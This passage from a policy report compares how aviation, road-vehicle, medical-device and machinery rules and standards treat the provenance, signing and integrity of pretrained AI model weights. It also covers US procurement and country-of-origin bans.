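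On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended Phase II and set up a task force to review the whole scheme. Officials cited the cost and paperwork, especially for small businesses. According to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, a companion memo told contracting officers to omit requirements for outside and government-led certification from new solicitations and remove them from existing contracts. Self-assessment and the underlying DFARS security clause stayed in force.

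SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that by September the department had received more than 1,100 responses from industry, over half of which supported the pause. The Cyber AB, which accredits the scheme's assessors, objected that self-assessment had already failed in the defence industry. The organisation has an interest in outside assessments, but its point applies to model records too, since a supplier that misdescribes its model in a bill of materials is unlikely to correct the description in a self-assessment. In late October Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the scheme's problems.

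The episode weakens the claim that purchasing terms change quickly, at least when the buyer is a government. Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA* estimates that changes to US procurement regulations can take two to four years or longer. Congress started CMMC in the defence act for fiscal 2020, but the department completed the rules only in autumn 2025 and then suspended the main outside check within a year. Private companies can agree terms faster, but any buyer that can add a requirement quickly can also drop it when suppliers complain about the cost.

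### Exclusion by country of origin

Some buyers want to exclude models from particular countries, which is a separate policy from requiring provenance or signatures. A ban on Chinese models, for example, would exclude one with a valid signature and a complete history but still admit an American model that somebody had poisoned.

The Pentagon already has such a ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that Section 1532 of the act bars the department from acquiring or using AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, or from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea more generally. The Secretary can grant waivers case by case for purposes such as research or counterterrorism.

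In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees proposed going further. Their report on Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, cited as examples Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), an article for the news site The Record, lists several of the report's 12 recommendations. They include a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, a standard for model provenance, and an AI bill of materials.

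The chairs argue that the models make American companies dependent on Chinese technology that would be slow and expensive to remove, as Huawei's network equipment was. They also warn that the models' behaviour and security may differ in ways that ordinary tests miss. If so, that supports looking at origin as well as test results, although a poisoned model from any country could also have flaws that ordinary tests miss.

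All three companies gave evidence to the committees, though none immediately answered The Record's request for comment. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb told investigators that it ran its customised Chinese models on servers in the United States. The committees accepted that doing so substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. After the committees extended the inquiry to DoorDash in July, Chinese industry experts cited in the state newspaper Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) said the inquiry was political and would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

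A ship's steering system would be harder to change than a customer-service assistant, because the supplier would have to retrain the model, repeat the tests and visit the ships. A buyer with a rule about country of origin would therefore want to know where the model came from before installation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) acknowledges in its joint report that this is difficult, because companies can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only because an independent developer identified the original model.

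A model's hash changes when somebody retrains or quantises it, so a list of banned hashes would miss the new version. The buyer needs a record that links each version to the one before it. Even a complete record does not settle what "origin" means. Researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing designed ResNet, PyTorch's developers trained their own weights for it, and a European supplier might retrain those weights on images that workers in a fourth country had labelled. The G7 list has a field for the producer's name but none for a country, so a ban would need its own definition of origin.

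A ban also makes the record less trustworthy. A supplier has little to lose by honestly listing the earlier models it built on if the list is there to help owners trace faults. If one of those models would disqualify it from the contract, it has a strong reason to write "developed in-house", and a signature on the list would not reveal the lie. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story, reports that the Trump administration is considering a milder measure that would require US companies to disclose publicly their use of Chinese models. A supplier could keep its contracts under such a rule, but it would still have to know which models it had built on, and customers might leave once it disclosed them.

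## What the rules for aircraft and road vehicles say about models

Aircraft and road vehicles are a fairer test than ships of whether existing software rules are enough. Aviation has had a software standard since 1982, and carmakers in much of the world must show that they can manage software updates before they can sell a new type of car. The main questions about each rule are whether it applies to a model's weights, requires a record of where they came from, requires a signature or another check for tampering, and covers a model that an outside party trained.

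### How DO-178C grades aircraft software

The main standard for software on civil aircraft is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. EUROCAE, its European counterpart, publishes it as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept the standard as a way to show that software meets their safety rules, though it is not law.

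Engineers first assess what would happen if the software failed. The worst plausible result sets the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developer must meet. An objective is something the developer must demonstrate, such as that the program satisfies its requirements.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, normally with the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
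| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major, with a significant loss of safety margin | 62 |
| D | Minor, such as some extra work for the crew | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

A camera system that reads runway signs could be Level D if it only gives pilots a reminder, and Level B if they rely on it to stay off an active runway. As with the vessel detector on a ship, the same model could face very different scrutiny in two products.

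At Levels A to C, the developer must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests of that code. The developer must also trace the code back to the requirements, so that no code is left without a purpose. This is hard for a neural network because no engineer can point to the weights that implement a requirement such as "recognise a stop sign at 100 metres".

The developer must also measure how much of the code the tests have run. In ordinary software, a low figure means that some branches are untested. But a single photograph can run almost all the code of an image-recognition network, so even a perfect figure is very little evidence of how the network will handle other photographs.

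### Whether weights count as parameter data

Model weights seem to fit DO-178C's category of *parameter data item*, a set of data that influences how software behaves without changing the executable program, and that the developer manages separately. Databases and configuration tables are typical examples. The category was new in DO-178C and is the first topic listed in the FAA's *Differences Tool*, which compares the standard with its predecessor.

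Model weights fit this definition well, so in aviation the argument that they are configuration data has a formal basis. In shipping, the same argument depends on a generous reading of the word "parameterization".

RTCA (2024), in a paper answering questions from industry, sets out the two objectives for checking these files. Objective 8 is that the file "is correct and complete", and Objective 9 is that verification of the file "is achieved". Only Objective 8 applies at Level D. Like E22's check on parameters, Objective 8 suits a table of engine limits much better than a model, because a model's weights have no design values to compare them with.

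DO-178C also lets developers verify a parameter file separately from the program, which makes later changes to the file cheaper. One condition is that they can verify all the program behaviour that results from the file's contents. Nobody can do that for a network that must handle every possible view of an airport, so the developer would have to verify the program and weights together and repeat the work after each retraining. This is expensive, but it has the benefit of tying the approval to one exact set of weights.

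Engineers have shown how a neural network that reads runway signs could meet the DO-178C objectives for the lower levels, first Level D and then, with two dissimilar networks running side by side, Level C. Aviation's own experts still doubt that the existing standards are enough, and their industry's years of using DO-178C make them more credible on this point than outside critics. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, from the engineering society SAE International, describes its purpose as finding out "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used" for AI in safety-critical aircraft systems.

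### What DO-178C requires for outside software

Under DO-178C, the developer must keep an index of the exact program and parameter files in the product, the instructions for building them, and any software reused from earlier projects. The index must include data integrity checks "if used", so a hash is optional. The standard does not require a digital signature.

It has no field for training data or for the models a network was derived from, but it makes software of unknown history difficult to use. Commercial off-the-shelf software has to meet the same objectives as software written for the aircraft. If the original developer's records are inadequate, the aircraft supplier must supply what is missing. For ResNet50, the supplier would need requirements and design records that PyTorch's developers had no reason to write, and it could not reconstruct them from the weights.

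This is a stronger barrier at Levels A to C than anything in the ship rules, and arguably stronger than a registry. It is weaker at Level D, where the objectives mostly concern what the software does rather than how its developers wrote it. A supplier with good test results could plausibly get a public model approved at that level without knowing who uploaded it.

The standard takes a similar approach to conversion tools. A developer must qualify a tool (show that it is dependable) if the tool replaces a required step and nobody verifies its output. A supplier that quantises a detector and then fully verifies the quantised version does not have to qualify the converter. Relying on verification is sound for ordinary errors, but less so for deliberate tampering with the converter, which tests may well miss.

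### Signatures on aircraft software

DO-178C does not require signatures, but the aviation industry has used them for years to deliver software. Airlines receive programs and databases as *loadable software parts*, which mechanics install without removing the computer from the aircraft. ARINC's *Guidance for Security of Loadable Software Parts Using Digital Signatures* (2025), also called ARINC 835-2, is a voluntary standard for protecting these parts. The full text is for sale. According to its public abstract, the standard uses digital signatures and certificates to establish that a part is intact and authentic, however it reaches the aircraft.

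For the runway-sign detector, the avionics supplier would put the program and the weights into one or more loadable parts and sign them. The airline would check the signatures on arrival, and a data loader, the device that copies software to the aircraft, would check them again. Aerospace Innovations' *Data transfer security*, a trade article that promotes some of the products it describes, covers a Teledyne loader that verifies signatures when it imports a part and again just before loading. According to *Loadable aircraft part signing* by Collins Aerospace, a large avionics supplier, the company sends its customers signed packages that follow ARINC 835 and the related ARINC 827 standard.

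This is good evidence that models should carry signatures. It shows that suppliers of safety-critical equipment can manage keys and certificates, and that their customers can check signatures during routine maintenance. A model inside a loadable part gets the same protection as the rest of the part, so an aircraft supplier may not need the OpenSSF format.

But the practice spread slowly. The contents list of ARINC's *Guidance for Security of Loadable Software Parts Using Digital Signatures* (2014), the previous edition, has separate chapters for the Airbus and Boeing processes. The *Software Distribution Security White Paper* (2022) from the US trade association AIA still made ARINC 835 signatures the first phase of its plan for the industry. Pen Test Partners, a security testing company, reports that most data loaders use an older protocol that checks whether software is damaged but not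 who sent it. Newer aircraft such as the Boeing 787 and Airbus A350 support certificates. A rule requiring signature checks on board would therefore be much easier to apply to new aircraft than to old ones.

An ARINC 835 signature also covers only the finished part, so it identifies the supplier but not those who worked on the model earlier.

### EASA's proposals

EASA is writing rules for AI that would fill several of these gaps. It published a concept paper with detailed guidance (Issue 02) in March 2024. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal for new specifications that responds to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), an aviation news report, said a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA (2026) did not list a second proposal when it summarised its work for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, but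 it did list a third issue of the concept paper, published on 3 June for a 10-week consultation.

None of this binds manufacturers yet. The concept paper is still the best guide to the coming rules, because EASA's rulemaking plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, bases the work on Issue 02 of that paper.

EASA discusses data in detail in that issue. Applicants should define what data the model needs, check the labels, and be able to trace the data from its origin through each processing step. EASA also distinguishes the trained model from the version that runs on the aircraft. Applicants should identify every conversion between the two and verify that it hasn't harmed the model's properties. Quantisation would be one such conversion. Configuration control, which includes giving each item an identity and a version and managing changes to it, covers the data and models as well as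 the code. EASA's earlier guidance already had sections on implementing a trained model, verifying the converted version and managing configurations.

Of all the aviation and road texts, the concept paper comes closest to a rule on pretrained models. Before reusing a trained model, an applicant should assess whether the model's original purpose, operating conditions and performance match the new use, and whether it has adequate technical documentation. For a commercial off-the-shelf model, the applicant should also analyse what the model does and deactivate functions the product does not need.

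A supplier that wanted to use ResNet50 would find that assessment difficult, because the model's original purpose was to sort everyday photographs, which clearly differs from reading runway signs. The supplier could argue that it kept only the layers that recognise edges and textures. EASA would then have to decide how much documentation is adequate for those layers, and a strict standard could rule out most public models.

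The assessment mainly covers suitability, so it would probably not distinguish a poisoned copy of ResNet50 from a clean one. EASA deals with tampering separately, by expecting applicants to identify and address AI-specific security risks. An applicant could use hashes and signatures to meet this expectation, but the paper does not prescribe them.

In its September summary, EASA says that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning process behind it. It then suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants, including how they selected, labelled and protected their datasets. None of the questions is about which earlier model the applicant started from, and the sample documentation in Bureau Veritas's guidance for ships also omits this.

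### The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard

Rules like EASA's usually rely on industry standards for the detailed engineering. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE has been working on one for machine learning since 2019, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. It would be used alongside DO-178C and cover the steps that DO-178C lacks, from preparing data to putting a trained model on the aircraft's computer.

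EUROCAE opened a draft of ED-324 for review in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, the committee told the FAA that it aimed to publish in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). Neither SAE nor EUROCAE appears to have announced publication since.

The draft went to registered reviewers and is not freely available, so public accounts give only its outline. The committee wants developers to describe the trained model precisely enough for other engineers to reproduce it on the target hardware. After conversion, a reviewer could then compare the installed version with the description. It is unclear from the outline whether developers must record which pretrained model they used.

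Guidance on security will probably come after ED-324. *WG-114*, the EUROCAE committee's work programme, lists a separate report on information security in AI development, with a target date of 31 December 2026. It also lists supporting information for ED-324 and an analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for mid-2027. A manufacturer that applies ED-324 as soon as it is published could therefore have good evidence that its model works but little guidance on how to stop somebody from replacing it.

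### Software updates under UN Regulation 156

The most relevant rule for road vehicles, *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), is already in force. It governs software updates in cars, lorries, trailers and some agricultural vehicles. It binds countries that apply it, and the EU has required it for all new cars since July 2024. The United States is not a party to the underlying agreement.

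The regulation defines software as the "digital data and instruction" in an electronic control system. Weights are digital data, so they count as software. Updates include changes to configuration parameters, so a retrained model counts as an update whether its weights are software or settings. The ship rules are less clear on this.

A carmaker must have a *software update management system*, a set of procedures for preparing, recording and delivering updates. An authority audits the procedures and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. If a supplier retrains the pedestrian detector in a car's emergency braking system, the carmaker must work out which cars can take the new version, which other systems it affects, and whether it changes anything the authorities relied on when they approved the car. If it does, the carmaker needs an extension of the approval or a new one. The carmaker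 must also keep a record of the update and tell owners about it.

The regulation links software to approvals through an identification number called the RXSWIN. *Software update management systems according to UNECE R156*, a guide from the testing company UL, uses steering as an example. The number starts with RX79, because Regulation 79 covers steering, followed by the manufacturer's own number for that version of the steering software. An inspector can read it through the car's diagnostic port. In April 2026 a UN task force discussed how to apply the number to more regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

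The RXSWIN has to change only when a modification leads to a new or extended approval. If the carmaker concludes that the retrained detector does not affect the approval, two cars could have the same number and different weights. The carmaker must keep a register of the software versions the number covers, with "integrity validation data" for each, which could be a hash. The carmaker must also be able to check that the software in a car matches the register, so the regulation provides much of what a signed manifest would.

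But the regulation also accepts a checksum, a simpler value meant for detecting accidental damage. With a common 32-bit checksum, an attacker can change a file and then adjust four other bytes so that the checksum matches again. Each weight in ResNet50 takes up four bytes, so the attacker could hide a change to the detector by altering one more weight among millions. A small amendment requiring a secure hash would prevent this.

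Regulation 156 also requires carmakers to protect the authenticity and integrity of every update, while the similar duty in E27 covers only security updates. Carmakers must protect updates from manipulation before delivery begins, too. A digital signature is the obvious way to show authenticity, although the regulation doesn't specify a method.

These duties don't cover the model's origin. The carmaker has to know exactly which detector it is sending, but it doesn't have to know that the supplier built it on ResNet50, or which copy of ResNet50 the supplier used.

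UN working papers support the view that Regulation 156 covers retraining. According to one, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, safety systems do not learn while the car is in use. Retraining creates a new version, which the manufacturer must verify, validate and have assessed again before sending it out under the regulation. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) likewise recommends that AI updates not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification. The document is only guidance, and its drafters dropped their plan to call it a resolution because it was not mature enough.

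### Suppliers, cybersecurity and AI safety standards

UN Regulation 155, the companion rule on cybersecurity, requires carmakers to identify and manage supplier-related risks for each type of vehicle, and to show how they handle their dependence on contracted suppliers and service providers. The threats a carmaker must consider include stolen signing keys and software manipulated before the update process began.

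The regulation doesn't mention pretrained models, so authorities could easily differ on how these duties apply to them. An authority could reasonably ask a carmaker how its supplier chose a pretrained model, but it could also accept an answer that covered only the supplier's own computers. As in the ship rules, the publisher of a free model is not a contracted supplier, so the company that downloads the model bears the risk.

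The UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that Regulation 155 maps closely to ISO/SAE 21434, the industry standard for vehicle cybersecurity. The standard is for sale, but its public contents list includes a chapter on work shared between companies, which covers assessing a supplier's abilities, asking for quotations and agreeing who is responsible for what. The standard also has requirements for off-the-shelf components, which can include open-source software. A company that uses one should gather the available security documentation and judge whether it is sufficient for the purpose.

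If the company treated ResNet50 as an off-the-shelf component, the standard would cover it even without a supply contract. The company would then have to notice that the file had no signature and little documentation, and decide what to do about it. But if its engineers think of the weights as a development tool or a starting point for training, rather than as a component, they may never assess them.

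ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI safety in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, but companies still have to buy it. Its table of contents lists data, testing, safety analysis, monitoring in use, and confidence in the software used to develop models. According to the public summary, it addresses risks from inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults. That list does not include deliberate tampering, so a carmaker would also need ISO/SAE 21434 for cybersecurity.

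### New rules for automated driving

A newer UN regulation covers vehicles that drive themselves in at least some conditions. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported its adoption on 24 June 2026, but it is not yet final. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the draft, provisionally number 185, counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July 2026. It could take effect at the end of January 2027.

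Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a legal analysis, explains that the rule is built around a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Authorities review the argument, audit the manufacturer's safety management and look at results from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Manufacturers must also provide for cybersecurity and software updates, monitor the vehicles in service and report significant safety events.

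This approach lets the manufacturer decide what evidence matters. A careful manufacturer could include the hash and history of each pretrained model, and a sceptical authority could ask for them. Another manufacturer could rely entirely on millions of kilometres of good driving, which would be persuasive evidence against ordinary faults but not against poisoning.

Published summaries of the rule do not mention any duty to record a model's origin. There is a parallel text for countries outside the binding agreement. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, lists six groups of provisions in that text, and none is specifically about models. The text has included a "statement on use of artificial intelligence", which trade associations for parts suppliers and carmakers tried to clarify in CLEPA and OICA's *ADS*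 (2025).

UN officials know that their AI guidance is incomplete. UNECE's *AI*, the proposal that led to a working group on the subject, says approval authorities "lack a frame of reference for auditing such development processes". The group's April draft, UNECE's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), identifies risks in five stages of a model's life, including training and data management. The group heard a presentation on ISO/PAS 8800 in London in June, according to UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It has since asked for an extension to June 2027 in UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026). The resulting document will be guidance, so the first approvals under Regulation 185 could come before authorities have agreed what to ask about a model.

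The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Applies to weights | Record of the model's origin | Signature or integrity check | Model trained by an outside party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding rules** | | | | |
| UN Regulation 156 | Yes, as digital data | No | Yes, by a method the carmaker chooses | Yes, once it is part of the car's software |
| UN Regulation 155 | Yes, as part of the vehicle's software | No | Protection required, method open | Through duties on supplier risk |
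| **Standards in use** | | | | |
| DO-178C | Yes by definition, but the checks fit badly | Only a list of previously developed software | Optional | Must meet the same objectives as other software |
| ARINC 835 | Yes, inside a loadable part | No | Signature on the finished part | Only as part of the supplier's product |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Yes, if engineers treat them as a component | Available documentation | No set method for models | As an off-the-shelf component |
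| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes | Mainly concerned with data | Tampering is outside its stated subject | Not specified in the public summary |
| **Drafts** | | | | |
| EASA concept paper, basis for NPA 2025-07 | Yes | Yes for data, less exact for earlier models | Configuration control, no set method | Yes, with an assessment before reuse |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Yes | Not public | Separate security report planned | Not public |
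| UN Regulation 185 | Yes, as part of the driving system | None in published summaries | Through cybersecurity and update duties | Only if the safety case covers it |

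## What the rules for medical devices, machinery and industrial controls say about models

No rule now in force for aircraft or cars requires a supplier to record which pretrained model it started from. The EU's AI Act will require this for many medical devices from August 2028. The same requirements were going to apply to factory machines, but in July 2026 the EU decided to treat them separately, and the European Commission still has to write the AI rules for them.

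Two products developed from ResNet50 illustrate the differences. One is a program that reads chest X-rays and warns a doctor of a collapsed lung. The other is a safety camera that stops a robot arm when a person comes too close.

### IEC 62304 and software of unknown provenance

IEC 62304 is the main international standard for developing medical software. Its 2006 text, amended in 2015, defines three safety classes for software. Class A software cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk of harm. Class B software could contribute to an injury that isn't serious, and class C software to a serious injury or death.

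Manufacturers choose the class after taking into account safeguards outside the software. If a radiologist reads every X-ray and the program only moves urgent ones to the top of the list, the manufacturer could argue for class B. If an emergency doctor relies on the program at night, the manufacturer would find it hard to justify a class lower than C.

The standard also has a category called *software of unknown provenance*, or SOUP. It covers generally available software that was not developed for use in a medical device, and older software without adequate development records. ResNet50 seems to qualify on both counts, because its developers trained it to sort everyday photographs and did not keep medical-grade records.

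Model weights count as software under the standard, because a program includes its "control data" and weights control what the program does. If the manufacturer froze the early layers of ResNet50, those weights are in the X-ray program unchanged and are clearly SOUP. If it retrained every layer, it could argue that ResNet50 was only a starting point and that the finished weights are its own work. The standard does not settle this. Treating the download as SOUP in both cases would be safer, since retraining does not reliably remove what somebody hid in the original.

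For SOUP in any class, the manufacturer must record the title, the maker and a unique designation, such as a version number or release date. A hash would be a good designation for a model, although the standard doesn't ask for one. In classes B and C, the manufacturer must also:

- state what the component has to do and how well
- state what hardware and software it needs
- consider how its failure could cause harm
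- check the maker's published list of known faults, if there is one

The last duty works well for an operating system, whose maker regularly publishes its faults, but it is of little use for model weights, because publishers rarely keep a list of the images a model gets wrong.

IEC 62304 therefore comes closer than the ship rules to requiring a record of where a model came from, but it covers only the immediate source. The manufacturer has to name ResNet50 but doesn't have to say what its developers trained it on. The standard also requires control of versions and changes, but not a signature.

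### What the FDA asks for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, which took effect in February 2026, is guidance, so manufacturers can use other methods that meet the law. But manufacturers must comply with section 524B of the main statute on medical devices, which since March 2023 has set duties for "cyber devices". These devices contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets the ability to connect to the internet broadly, so a USB port can be enough.

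The manufacturer of a cyber device must have processes that give reasonable assurance of the device's cybersecurity, and breaking this rule is a prohibited act. The manufacturer must also give the FDA a software bill of materials that covers commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

It is unclear whether that list has to include a model, because the law refers to software components and doesn't mention weights. The FDA could settle this with a brief clarification in its guidance. For now, a manufacturer that followed IEC 62304 and treated ResNet50 as SOUP would find it hard to justify leaving the model out, but one that regarded the weights as its own data could probably omit them.

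The reason for wanting such a list is the same as for ordinary software. The FDA points to URGENT/11 and SweynTooth, two sets of flaws in widely used third-party components that raised safety concerns across many kinds of medical device. A malicious copy of a popular model could spread in the same way.

The FDA is more specific about integrity than the road and ship rules are. It says that its security objectives, which include authenticity and integrity, apply to devices containing AI. It also recommends that devices accept software updates only if they have valid cryptographic authentication. This would cover a new X-ray model delivered as a software update, whether or not the update fixed a security flaw. Keyfactor, a company that sells signing technology, lists signed and verified updates among the evidence a manufacturer should have ready.

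The FDA wants the amount of evidence to depend on cybersecurity risk, which it separates from the harm a software fault could cause. In its example, an unconnected thermometer needs few security controls, but one that feeds a safety-critical control loop or connects to other devices needs many more. A class C program could therefore need less security evidence than a class B program that is more exposed.

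This makes sense for attacks through a network, but a poisoned model enters through the developer's download, before the device exists. A reviewer who looked only at the finished device's connections would miss it. The FDA lists the supply chain among the matters that may need attention, and its guidance also covers devices with no network connection, so a reviewer has grounds to ask about the download.

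### The FDA's draft guidance on AI

In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks manufacturers that used a pretrained model to name the dataset it was trained on and explain how they obtained the model. For the X-ray program, the manufacturer would name ImageNet and say it downloaded the model from PyTorch. The draft also covers data poisoning as a cybersecurity threat.

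A careful reviewer could then ask for the hash of the download and how the manufacturer knew the file was genuine, but the draft doesn't require either. As far as public sources show, the guidance is still a draft. The FDA put the final version on its "B-list" of guidance it will publish if resources allow.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA's final guidance on *predetermined change control plans* is dated 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The law firm Ballard Spahr explains that a manufacturer with such a plan can update its AI after approval without a new application for each change the plan covers.

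In the three parts of a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For the X-ray program, the manufacturer might plan to retrain the model whenever a hospital buys a new type of scanner, and to release the retrained model only if it still finds at least 95% of collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images.

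The FDA agrees on the tests with the manufacturer before an update is made, and the manufacturer can't lower the 95% threshold even if a release is late. This is stricter than the change procedure for ships, where the supplier often makes an update first and then decides how much testing it needs.

When the FDA approves a plan for updating a model, the later weights don't exist yet, so the manufacturer can't sign them before approval, as the proposal requires. The manufacturer could still sign each new model together with its test results and a reference to the approved plan. An inspector could then check that the model in a hospital came from the plan, even though the FDA had never seen that model.

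### IEC 61508 and software that already exists

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that keep industrial equipment safe, and many standards for particular industries build on it. It sets four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, which is the strictest. Its definition of software includes data as well as programs, so it covers a model's weights.

The 2010 edition gives a company three routes for using software that already exists in a safety function:

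1. The original developers followed IEC 61508.
2. The software has proved itself in use.
3. The company assesses the software afterwards and fills the gaps in the evidence.

Whichever route it takes, the company also needs a safety manual that describes the component precisely enough for others to use it safely.

ResNet50 fails the first route because its developers were not building safety equipment. The third route has the same problem as DO-178C, which is that nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights.

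The second route sounds more promising for a model that thousands of companies have used, but it needs a great deal of evidence. Suppose the safety camera must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the limit for SIL 2 in equipment that operates continuously. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). To be 95% confident that the rate is below the limit, the company needs this chance to be no more than 0.05 when λ is 10⁻⁶:

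*T* = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3,000,000 hours

A thousand cameras running day and night would need 125 days without a dangerous failure to reach this total. The company would also need to show that it would have heard about any failure, and that the cameras worked in similar conditions. Downloads of ResNet50 don't count, because nobody records the hours or the failures, and most users aren't detecting people near robots. If the company retrains the camera's model, the old hours are weak evidence that the new weights are safe.

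As with a self-driving car's record on the road, even three million good hours would not rule out poisoning.

IEC 61508 requires the company to identify existing software and control changes to it. Where a malicious act is reasonably foreseeable, the company should also analyse the security threats, using guidance from the IEC 62443 series. IEC 61508 does not require a particular signature method.

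### Outside components under IEC 62443-4-1

The parts of IEC 62443-4-1, the secure-development standard, that IACS left out of its ship rules are the ones that matter most for pretrained models:

| Practice | Requirement | Effect on the safety camera |
|---|---|---|
| SM-6 | Provide a way to verify the integrity of programs, scripts and other important files | The supplier needs a hash or signature for the weights, if it considers them important |
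| SM-9 | Identify and manage the security risks of all external components | The supplier has to examine ResNet50, including how it obtained the file |
| SM-10 | Make sure that outside firms developing security-relevant components to order follow the standard too | A contractor that trains the camera's model has to work to the same rules |

These practices, together with SM-8 on protecting signing keys, cover much of what advocates of signing want. SM-9 is especially useful because it applies to any external component, whether or not there is a contract with the publisher.

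As with ISO/SAE 21434, a supplier has to recognise a model as a component and can choose how deeply to investigate it. It could record a trusted source and a matching hash, or note only that ResNet50 is popular. An assessor who knew nothing about models might accept either.

IEC 62443-4-1 appears in the rules for several industries. The FDA names it as one possible framework for medical devices, and a draft European machinery standard includes it as an alternative to the draft's own method. If its committee added an explanation that external components include pretrained weights, that could improve practice in all these industries.

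### New work on AI in safety functions

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 contains little on machine learning. ISO and IEC published a first attempt to fill this gap in 2024, the technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469). It contains no requirements, but it distinguishes between AI inside a safety function, ordinary safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions.

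A simpler safeguard alongside the AI can make the model's origin much less important. If a conventional laser scanner also stops the robot arm whenever a person approaches, a poisoned camera model might slow production but could not easily hurt anyone. This works only where a simple safeguard exists, and there is no equivalent for checking whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung.

ISO and IEC are writing a fuller specification, TS 22440, in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. The committee vote on the examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC, and neither body appears to have published any of the three parts since. BSI, the British standards body, says the work covers, in general terms, how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. That could lead to advice on poisoned models,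 but the public summary does not mention signatures or origin.

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint principles for industrial operators on AI in *operational technology*, the computers that control physical processes such as water treatment. The agencies advise operators to understand the AI, consider whether they need it, put someone in charge of it, and keep people and fail-safes in place. They also want operators to press suppliers to disclose how they have built AI into their products, and they advise against letting language models make safety decisions.

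The principles are voluntary. They are most useful as a source of questions a factory can ask before it buys the camera, but the supplier is free to answer vaguely.

### The Machinery Regulation

EU law has more force. The Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. It covers machines from packaging lines to loading cranes.

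The regulation's section headed "Protection against corruption" requires manufacturers to identify software and data that are critical to safety and make sure they are "adequately protected against accidental or intentional corruption". This requirement covers the safety camera's weights whether the manufacturer calls them software or data, which avoids the argument over configuration data in the ship rules.

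The machine must also be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely, and it must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. If a technician replaced the camera's model, the machine should have a record of the change. But the duty to show what is installed covers only software, so a manufacturer that called the weights "data" could display the program's version and leave out the model's.

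Another clause requires a five-year log of the safety software versions uploaded after the machine goes on sale. This would help establish which model was running when a machine's arm hit a worker. But the log is only for national authorities that make a reasoned request, so the regulation gives the factory owner no right to see it.

None of these duties covers the model's origin, so a manufacturer could perfectly protect a model that was poisoned before it was installed. The regulation does apply to some outside developers, because software that ensures a safety function can itself be a safety component. A company that sold the person-detecting model separately for use as a safety component would have its own duties as a manufacturer, but the publisher of ResNet50 would not, because it never offered the file for that purpose.

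A European standard, EN 50742, will give the details on protection against corruption. *Safety of Machinery*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, confirms that the standard covers data as well as software that could influence safety. *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, an article from IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, describes four security levels based on how exposed the machine is and how capable an attacker might be. The protective measures include starting only software that the manufacturer has signed. Manufacturers could instead follow the IEC 62443 series, including IEC 62443-4-1, which would require them to examine external components.

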